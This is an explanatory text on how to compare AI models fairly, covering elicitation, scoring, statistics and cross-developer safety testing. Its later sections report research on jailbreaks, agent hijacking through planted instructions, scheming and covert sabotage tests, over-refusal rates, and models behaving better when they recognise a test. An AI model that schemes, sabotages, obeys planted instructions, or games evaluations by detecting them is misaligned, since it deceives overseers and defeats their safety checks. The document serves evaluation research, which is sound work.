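The sample of models on a leaderboard also depends on which base models people choose to fine-tune. Qwen models are over-represented, probably because fine-tuning them produces large and visible gains. If so, an average over all entries would overstate how much the same methods improve other base models.

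The statistical correction that Liu and colleagues used reduces exaggeration in published results, but, as they acknowledge, it can't account for designs that nobody trained or reported. Analysts can reduce this problem by using collections such as OlmPool, which includes designs that turned out badly.

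## Keeping test conditions comparable

Adjusting for differences in training is of little use if the scores came from different tests. Evaluators have much more control over testing than over training, because they can rerun a test without training a model. They have to choose between a standardised test, which gives every model the same prompts, tools and settings, and a best-elicited test, in which they adjust these for each model to find out what it can do. This adjustment is called elicitation.

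### The same prompts or the best prompts

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute announced it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the network's *Best Practice*, evaluators should always score all models with the same criteria and graders, but how far they should standardise the prompts and settings that produce the answers depends on the aim of the test.

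Identical prompts can be unfair because a prompt may suit one model and not another. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on testing and running language models, Verma (2026) put the same five worked examples in front of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only the order of the examples. Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8 to 69.8 per cent, and the original order gave the lowest score. A model that scored 60 per cent would therefore rank above or below Qwen3-8B depending on the order.

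A company that wants to swap the model behind an existing product, without rewriting its prompts, should run a standardised test with those prompts. A team that will spend weeks adapting its prompts to whichever model it picks needs to know the best result it can get from each model. So does anyone assessing whether a model could help with something dangerous, since a determined user may find a better prompt than the evaluator's first one. If the budget allows both tests, the gap between a model's two scores indicates how much work the model needs before it performs well.

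The Network built on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST released the draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the Network's July guidance still links to the draft. The final version may also get a different number, since a related NIST draft from November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is numbered SP 2400-801, part of a new series.

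### Equal effort and separate questions

Models' best scores are comparable only if evaluators put the same effort into eliciting each one. Trying thirty prompts on one model and two on another is unfair in the same way as comparing a tuned optimiser with an untuned one. Before starting, evaluators should fix the number of prompts to try, the settings they may change and the compute they may use, and they should record everything they try. Even then, someone who knows one model well will tend to get better results from it. Inviting each developer to suggest prompts, under the same limits, would reduce this advantage.

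Picking the best of several prompts inflates the score, just as picking the best of several checkpoints does. If ten prompts work equally well and each score has an independent chance error of 3 points, the highest score will be too high by about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points on average. The score of a rival tested with only one prompt is not inflated in this way.

The solution is to report the score on questions that played no part in choosing the prompt. The Network calls failing to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets: two to five questions for examining the model's behaviour by hand, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final test.

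Those shares make results on a small benchmark less precise. Keeping a quarter of 500 questions for the final test leaves 125, which doubles the standard error. The Network adds that large benchmarks don't need such a large tuning share. With a small benchmark, evaluators could tune on a different benchmark of the same kind and save all 500 questions for the final test.

### Reading the answers

Even identical scoring can favour one model. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, asked three models to label 100 sentences as positive or negative. Their software, AuditKIT, first counted an answer as correct only if it nearly matched the label. They then added a rule that picked the label out of a longer answer:

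| Model | Near-exact match | Label picked out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 90% | 96% |

The first rule missed about a third of Llama-2's correct answers because the model had surrounded the right label with other text. It missed none of Llama-3.1's. The new rule also moved Qwen from second place to first, but none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The first column is still the right one for a buyer whose software accepts only the bare label.

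Verma saved Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems and scored them with three rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4 per cent accuracy. Taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation, gave 54.6 because it often picked up an intermediate step. Evaluators should check their scoring rule by hand on a sample of answers from every model, because a rule that works for one model may fail on another.

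Scores on multiple-choice tests can also depend on how the evaluator obtains the answer. The evaluator can let the model write its answer, or can read the probability the model gives each letter at the position where the answer should come. Verma tried both with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Written answers scored 77.2 per cent without worked examples and 75.2 with five. Reading the probabilities gave 75.8 after a plain prompt but 21.1 after a chat-style prompt. The last score is worse than guessing because the answer did not reliably come at the position the scoring program examined.

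This matters more for some models than others. The gap between scores from written answers and scores from probabilities after a chat-style prompt was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. In another of Verma's tests, Mistral-7B scored 51 per cent on MMLU. An evaluator who used the faulty method for both models would therefore probably have ranked Mistral-7B far above Qwen3-14B.

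### Room to reason and number of attempts

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may write. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same GSM8K problems under different limits:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

In a second experiment, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven answers and brought no improvement. The average answer grew from 290 to 293 tokens, so the higher limit took almost no extra computation. Evaluators can safely set the limit well above what most answers need, and should report how many answers were cut off.

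Using the same token limit for every model can put some models at a disadvantage. At 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6 per cent with its "thinking" mode off but 8.4 per cent with it on. In that mode the model reasons at length before answering, and the reasoning used up all the tokens. A comparison at this limit would have made the model seem worse at mathematics when it reasons.

Many models let the user choose a level of reasoning effort, but "high" may not mean the same amount of computation for models from different developers. Evaluators can match the tokens or money spent instead of the level names, or test each model at its highest level to find out what it can do.

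The number of attempts allowed per task can reverse a ranking. In an invented example with 100 tasks, model A always solves the same 60 and never solves the other 40, while model B has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A solves 60 and B solves about 30 on average, but if a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, A still solves 60 and B solves about 97.

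| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 30% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60% | 83% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 60% | 0.2% |

The middle row, known as pass@5, suits work in which a program can check the attempts and keep a good one. The last row suits work in which every attempt has to succeed. To estimate these figures for a task, an evaluator makes n attempts, counts the c successes and calculates what would happen with k attempts drawn from the n:

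pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53 per cent, and all-2 is 3/45, or 7 per cent.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make repeated attempts at each task a basic requirement. They had run each task five times on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability (a combination of consistency, robustness and how well the models could predict their own failures) improved only slightly. Evaluators cannot detect such a difference if they run each task only once.

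### The scaffold around an agent

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, manages what it remembers and decides when it should stop. These invented success rates show what can happen:

| | Scaffold S | Scaffold T |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54% | 57% |
| Model B | 46% | 63% |

Model A leads by 8 points with scaffold S, and model B leads by 6 with scaffold T. If S's developers built it while working with model A, using S for both models standardises the test but hardly makes it neutral. When each model uses the scaffold that suits it better, B scores 63 and A scores 57.

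Running every model in every scaffold is the best way to find such an interaction. If that is impractical, a reasonable alternative is to test each model twice, once in a simple shared scaffold and once in its developer's own. Both tests should have the same limits on tokens, time, money and tools, or the effect of a larger budget may be mistaken for that of a better design.

### Compression and serving software

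Two evaluators may test different versions of a model under the same name. One version may be quantised, meaning that its weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a version compressed to four bits per weight. The compressed version scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval, where the difference was only five of 164 programming problems. A compressed Mistral-7B scored 2.6 to 4.9 points higher than the original on all three tests, which Verma attributed to noise. These experiments don't justify expecting a particular loss from compression, but they are a reason to test the version that people will use.

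Arora and colleagues describe how compression confounded one of their comparisons. To fit two models on one processor, they compressed Llama-2-13B to four bits and left Llama-3.1-8B uncompressed. On questions about Nvidia's annual report, the compressed model gave the right number 41 per cent of the time and the uncompressed model 38 per cent. The gap is within the margin of error, but even a large gap could not be attributed to the models alone, because only one was compressed.

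The serving engine, the software that runs the model, can matter more than compression. Verma cites a 2026 study in which Pape and colleagues ran one reasoning model on five engines with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. The model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points. Part of the variation came from default settings that users could correct, and the rest from small numerical differences caused by the engines' speed optimizations. Few readers could have spotted such a problem in published work. Among papers that ran models locally but released no code, only about 36 per cent named the engine.

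Evaluators who rent a model from a provider see even less of the set-up. The Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different precision or context lengths, and advises evaluators to compare their results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores. Five exploratory questions are too few, because a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent would add only half a wrong answer on average. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect such a fall.

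Speed tests are even easier to confound. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on one H100 processor with ordinary research software, 32 problems at a time, and got 654 tokens a second. The same model produced 13,393 on the serving engine vLLM. Elsewhere Verma reports 2,236 tokens a second for Qwen3-32B on vLLM. Comparing that figure with the 654 for Qwen3-8B would make the larger model look 3.4 times as fast. But in a single set of tests with both models on vLLM, the smaller model produced 13,106 tokens a second and was 5.9 times as fast as the larger one.

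### Score against cost

When models use different amounts of reasoning, attempts or tools, there may be no budget that is fair to all of them. Plotting score against cost avoids having to pick one. Verma measured both for three Qwen models on 512 GSM8K problems, assuming a price of $4 an hour for an H100:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.0% | $0.025 |
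| Qwen3-14B | 94.7% | $0.032 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5% | $0.129 |

The 32-billion model is a poor choice for this task. It costs four times as much per correct answer as the 14-billion model and got one fewer problem right. The choice between the 8-billion and 14-billion models depends on how much a correct answer is worth. For every 1,000 problems, the 14-billion model gets about 27 more right and costs about $0.008 more. Each additional correct answer costs about 11 times as much as the 8-billion model's average correct answer, though both amounts are tiny.

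A single point per model can still mislead, because a model that does best with a small budget may not do best with a large one. Running each model at several levels of effort gives a curve, and the curves may cross, as they did for training compute. Evaluators have started to publish the necessary data. For example, the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists cost, response time and token use alongside the score.

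Cost figures need controlled conditions too. On the same processor, Verma's cost for a million tokens from Qwen3-8B ranged from $7.96 when the engine handled one request at a time to $0.063 when it handled many together. That 127-fold difference is far larger than the fivefold difference between the cheapest and most expensive models in the table. Providers' prices are a better measure for someone who rents models, but they can change overnight and include the provider's profit or loss.

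### Comparing how well models predict text

Some tests measure how well a model predicts existing text instead of asking it for answers. The usual measure, perplexity, can't be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. A model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the total loss:

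L = −Σ ln p(token)

With T tokens, perplexity is

perplexity = e^(L/T)

Dividing by T causes the problem. A tokenizer that cuts the text into more pieces makes each piece easier to predict and so lowers the perplexity, even if the model gives the whole text the same probability. The number of bytes, B, that the text occupies in a computer's memory does not depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by B instead, and by ln 2 to convert the result to bits, gives

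bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Take a text of 1,000 bytes and two invented models:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 2.0 | 500 | 7.4 | 0.721 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.4 | 480 | 11.0 | 0.692 |

Model A has the lower perplexity, but model B predicts the text better. It gives the text a probability e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as high. Readers can convert a published perplexity themselves if they know the number of tokens and bytes:

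bits per byte = log₂(perplexity) × T / B

Both models must still read the same text, with the same amount of earlier text available to them. The measure is also unsuitable for comparing languages, since a letter of the Latin alphabet usually takes one byte and a Chinese character three.

### Telling a gap from noise

Suppose that two models answer the same 500 questions under identical conditions, and one gets 73 per cent right and the other 70. If the two results came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

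√(0.73 × 0.27 / 500 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 2.9 points

The 3-point gap would then be about one standard error, which is very weak evidence of a real difference. But the models answered the same questions, and the same ones will often have been hard for both. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which model is better.

Say that there are 61 of these, and that the first model was right on b = 38 of them and the second on c = 23. The gap is still (38 − 23) / 500, or 3 points, but its standard error is now

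√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(61 − 225/500) / 500 ≈ 1.6 points

The gap is nearly two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0 to 6 points, so the first model is probably better. Getting the same precision from two separate samples would take nearly 1,700 questions for each model. This paired comparison needs no extra testing, but it needs each model's result on every question. Arora and colleagues kept only the totals for their three models, so they could not run a paired test.

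Models may also answer the same question differently each time. The Network notes that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers group requests. Repeating each question K times reduces this source of error but not the error from having only a limited set of questions:

standard error = √((V_between + V_within / K) / n)

V_between is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and V_within is the variance between attempts at the same question. If V_between is 0.12 and V_within is 0.09, a model's score on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points with one attempt per question and 1.7 with five. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 1.5.

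That calculation treats the 500 questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the average over that larger set generalised accuracy, and distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark. The standard error for benchmark accuracy leaves out V_between, so in the example it is 1.3 points with one attempt and 0.6 with five. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions, which are what most readers care about.

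Keller and colleagues also recommend mixed models, statistical models that estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

Mixed models treat question difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution, so the results on all questions inform the estimate for each one. Keller and colleagues fitted mixed models to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The accuracy estimates were close to simple averages but had narrower intervals.

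The method can also reveal flaws in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties had little to do with the question writers' difficulty labels. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy task, results on the table task varied less between repeated attempts at the same question but more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from repeating the fallacy questions and from adding new table questions.

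The narrower intervals depend on the formula being right. The simple version assumes that a question hard for one model is equally hard for every other model of the same ability. This assumption fails if one model is strong in chemistry and another in physics. A paired comparison doesn't make this assumption and is safer for comparing two models. Mixed-effects models are more useful when there are many models, questions and repeated attempts.

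None of these intervals accounts for the effect of the prompt, which can be far larger. When Verma tested five orders of the same worked examples, Qwen3-8B scored 35.8, 51.0, 48.0, 69.8 and 68.9 per cent, an average of 54.7. With 1,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.6 points, while the standard deviation between the orders is 14.5 points. Doubling the number of questions would hardly have made that comparison more reliable, but averaging over several orders would have helped a great deal.

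## Comparing safety behaviour across developers

Developers agree on the right answer to a mathematics problem but often disagree about how a model should behave. Researchers in a project led by participants in an Anthropic fellowship generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to favour one principle over another. Anthropic reports that its own models and those from OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists coaching whistleblowers among the failures found in recent models, although some people would approve of it. A test based on one company's rules can therefore give lower scores to models that follow another's.

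Many safety tests also come from the developers themselves. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that in-house red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, tends to favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name. A developer may also keep adjusting its model until it passes the company's tests, while a rival's model has had no such preparation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that any model released this way will have passed, so its passes are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

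### Two companies test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API (a service that lets outside programs use a model) and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models and compared them with its Claude models.

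Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the models, such as filters, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products that people used. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, since it had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, lists similar problems on the other side:

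| Difference | Whose tests | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers found the prompts using particular models | OpenAI | Favours Claude, unless OpenAI has since fixed the weaknesses |
| Most scheming scenarios targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models | OpenAI | Same |
| Tests left out a type of message that only OpenAI's models accept | OpenAI | Lowers OpenAI's scores |
| The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers | OpenAI | Lowers Claude's scores |
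| Models used tools through plain text, against OpenAI's advice | Anthropic | May lower the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Claude models did much of the scoring | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Some tests write the start of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API does not allow outsiders to do | Anthropic | Unknown |

Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it measured. This result is fairly convincing because the plain-text tools, if they had any effect, would have put o3 at a disadvantage. Anthropic also found GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users cause harm. The tools probably don't explain that result, since these models often complied after little more than a direct request.

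### Tests built against one model

One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model follows its system message (the standing instructions from whoever set it up) when a user tries to make it do otherwise. Human red-teamers had come up with the user messages while working with particular models and versions, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to every other model. Both Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the examples targeted its own models.

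An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Models A and B are equally safe, and each fails on 100 of 1,000 possible prompts:

| | B fails | B resists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A resists | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose red-teamers try 1,000 prompts on model A, keep the 100 that make it fail, and replay those on both A and model B. A fails every time and B fails 40 per cent of the time, so B looks far safer. If the red-teamers had selected the prompts using B instead, the scores would be reversed. B's lead comes entirely from the choice of prompts. In a real comparison, nobody could tell from the replayed test alone whether a true difference in safety also contributed to such a lead.

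The bias can also run the other way. Suppose A's developer trains a new version on the 100 prompts, and it fails on only 10 of them. The new version appears safer than B, which still fails on 40, but if it learned to handle only those prompts, it will fail on new ones as often as before. OpenAI runs the system-message test as part of its model releases, so o3 may have had some of this advantage.

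Evaluators can make the test fairer by putting equal effort into attacking each model and pooling the prompts that work. In the example, the pool would hold 160 prompts, and each model would fail on 100 of them. Evaluators can also search for the best attack on each model separately, with the same budget, and measure how well it works on requests they did not use in the search.

OpenAI's scheming tests have a similar origin. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research built 13 scenarios in which a model might deceive people or break a promise to reach a goal. They developed almost all of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, chiefly o3-mini, yet found almost no difference between the two developers' models. Because o3 and o4-mini may not share o3-mini's weaknesses, this result doesn't show that OpenAI's models would do better on a neutral test.

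OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, which measures a model's behaviour in that scenario quite well, but the sample for a claim about scheming in general is only 13 scenarios. Averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that schemes in 65 of 100 runs of one scenario and never in the other twelve averages 5 per cent, the same as a model that schemes in 5 per cent of runs of every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model's rate was zero, below 5 per cent and below 50 per cent.

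### Message formats, graders and refusals

Unlike Claude models, OpenAI's models accept a "developer message" as well as a system message. OpenAI left developer messages out of the comparison to make it more direct. In one test, a model had to act as a mathematics tutor and avoid giving away the answer. The GPT models did poorly with a system message alone, but adding a developer message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 and o3's above 0.98. The higher scores are more relevant to a company that builds its product with developer messages, even though Claude has no equivalent.

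An automatic grader caused a different problem in OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The test used 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked an answer as harmful when the model had steered the request towards something safe. The Claude models did this more often than OpenAI's models.

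Suppose that two models each give a harmful answer 2 per cent of the time. The grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of the first model's safe answers and 5 per cent of the second's. The measured failure rates are

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3.0 per cent and 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.9 per cent

The second model looks more than twice as dangerous. When harmful answers are rare, most of the apparent failures can be grading errors, even with a good grader. OpenAI's main measure made this worse because it averaged only the tenth of attempts scored as most harmful, where wrongly flagged answers are concentrated. Evaluators who check the scoring by hand should therefore include answers that the grader passed, and should not know which model wrote each answer.

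Evaluators need to read hallucination rates (how often a model states something false) together with refusal rates. When OpenAI tested factual knowledge without web access, the two Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and made many more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

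These invented results for 100 questions have the same pattern:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 12 | 18 | 70 | 60% |
| Willing model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |

The cautious model makes fewer than a third as many errors, but its answers are no more likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, the cautious model scores 12 − 18k and the other scores 40 − 60k, so the cautious model is better when k is greater than 2/3. For medical questions k may be far higher, and for a pub quiz it is close to zero. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty. However, a model that declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong should have had a higher ratio of right to wrong answers than one that answered nearly everything, unless it knew fewer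 of the facts.

A model's caution also depends on the test. In Anthropic's most extreme scenarios, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4 per cent, while Sonnet 4's was below 1 per cent.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A model may appear safe because it lacks an ability. OpenAI noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted jailbreaks in less common languages, such as Guarani, apparently because they did not understand the request. More often, greater ability raises a model's safety score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

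They first calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models. They put the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks on a common scale and, as in observational scaling laws, took the first principal component, which captured 70.8 per cent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with all the benchmarks scored so that higher means safer:

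| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
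| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. TruthfulQA therefore follows general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Its correlation with training compute was 0.83, so a developer could expect a better score just from training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

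How a benchmark defines its score can create the correlation. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, combines two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

Lower Brier scores are better, but the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. Calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, so it is much better for comparing calibration between models.

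The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. With that sample size, a correlation weaker than about 0.39 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so the figures for human-written jailbreaks and BBQ are compatible with no relationship. The 95 per cent interval for Chatbot Arena runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Several models also belong to the same families, which makes all the estimates less certain.

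A deeper objection to treating a high correlation as a fault is that if more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, users are better off with them, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark correlated with capability can measure a real safety property. They argue that such properties will probably improve with scale, so researchers should work on problems that scale won't fix. Their complaint is that gains from scale are credited to safety research, which matters when comparing components but much less when choosing a system.

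The correlation may also arise because developers who can afford to train the most capable models can also afford more safety training. A regression on capability could then attribute the effect of that training to capability. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because an unreliable test will correlate weakly with everything.

### Reporting safety at a given level of capability

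One way to allow for capability is to fit a line to a set of reference models and report how far a new model's safety score is above or below it. Suppose that the line is

expected safety score = 50 + 6 × capability score

Model A has a capability score of 4 and a safety score of 78. Model B has a capability score of 1 and a safety score of 64. The safety scores expected at those capability levels are 74 and 56, so A is 4 points above its expected score and B is 8 points above. A is safer on this test, but B is further ahead of models with similar capability. If models typically fall about 5 points from their expected scores, the 4-point difference between A's and B's margins has a standard error of about 7, so it is too small to show that B's developer did better safety work.

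Evaluators should publish the raw, capability and adjusted scores and name the reference models they used. They should leave the safety benchmark out of the capability score and avoid applying the line to models far more capable than any used to fit it.

For dangerous abilities, it is often possible to make a simpler adjustment for a model's general ability. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Claude models succeeded at sabotage more often than OpenAI's, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general ability as agents. Adjusted for that ability, o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage. In a hypothetical example, model A completes the ordinary task in 60 per cent of runs and both tasks in 12 per cent, while model B completes the ordinary task in 20 per cent and both in 6 per cent. A succeeds at sabotage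 twice as often overall, but among runs in which the model completes the ordinary task, A's sabotage rate is 20 per cent (12/60) and B's is 30 per cent (6/20). This comparison is still imperfect, because B probably completed only the easier tasks.

An adjusted score should never replace the raw one when assessing risk, since a capable model's rare failures may do more harm than a weak model's frequent ones. Airia's *Your AI Safety Tests May Already Be Obsolete* quotes Anthropic describing Claude Mythos Preview as its "best-aligned model to date" and also as the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk.

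### Before and after safeguards

Safeguards create a similar need for two scores. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies must test for dangerous capabilities before adding safety measures, and then test whether those measures work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes the case for publishing both results so that policymakers can use them. Consider the share of dangerous tasks that two invented models complete:

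| | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 8% |
| Model B | 80% | 8% |

The comparison needs both the first and last columns. The models look equally safe in the last column, but B is safe only as long as its safeguards hold, and someone who got past them would have a far more dangerous tool. The first column alone doesn't show that B's safeguards stop nine tenths of the successes while A's stop one fifth.

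The evaluator can also use the two scores to decide what to investigate next. If the rate is high before safeguards are added and low after, as with B, the evaluator should spend most of their effort trying to get past the safeguards. If it is high both times, the safeguards are not working. A rate that rises after safeguards are added usually means the first test failed to bring out what the model could do.

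The score before safeguards matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind both papers, has published a toolkit for measuring the "safety gap" between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that this gap is growing.

### Models that recognise a test

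A model may behave better when it recognises that it is in a test. UK AISI, which examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, calls this a key issue in evaluating alignment. If models differ in how often they notice, a comparison can go badly wrong:

measured rate = (1 − r) × u + r × v

r is the share of tests that the model recognises, u is how often it misbehaves in tests it doesn't recognise, and v is how often it misbehaves in those it does. Suppose that two models both have u = 10 per cent and v = 0. One recognises 20 per cent of tests and has a measured rate of 8 per cent. The other recognises 80 per cent and has a measured rate of 2 per cent. The second looks four times safer, although the two would behave identically in situations that neither took for a test.

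Recognition also complicates before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training models to reason about a set of rules against scheming lowered covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. It warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. By the formula, recognition could account for o3's whole drop, with its behaviour in unrecognised tests unchanged, only if o3 recognised at least 1 − 0.4/13, or about 97 per cent, of the tests after training. Recognition could easily account for part of the drop.

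Greater capability can raise or lower the measured rate of scheming. Apollo Research ran scheming tests dating from December 2024 on newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found more scheming in the more capable ones. It also expects the most capable models to recognise increasingly often that they are being tested, which makes the results less useful. A lower rate in a more capable model could therefore mean that it behaves better or that it is better at recognising tests.

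Evaluators can report how often each model mentioned being in a test and give separate misbehaviour rates for runs with and without such a mention. This helps only if the models write down when they recognise a test. The runs without a mention may also come from different scenarios for each model, so a fair comparison would use scenarios that neither model recognised as tests.

### American tests of Chinese models

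The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published the most prominent government comparisons of models from different countries. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, an attack called agent hijacking.

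Chance cannot explain a gap between 94 and 8 per cent, but differences in how the models were run might explain some of it. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through their vendors' APIs, but it can't have done this for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI may have tested those two together with their developers' filters, while it tested DeepSeek's models alone. The fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, because its weights are also public and it can be run in the same way.

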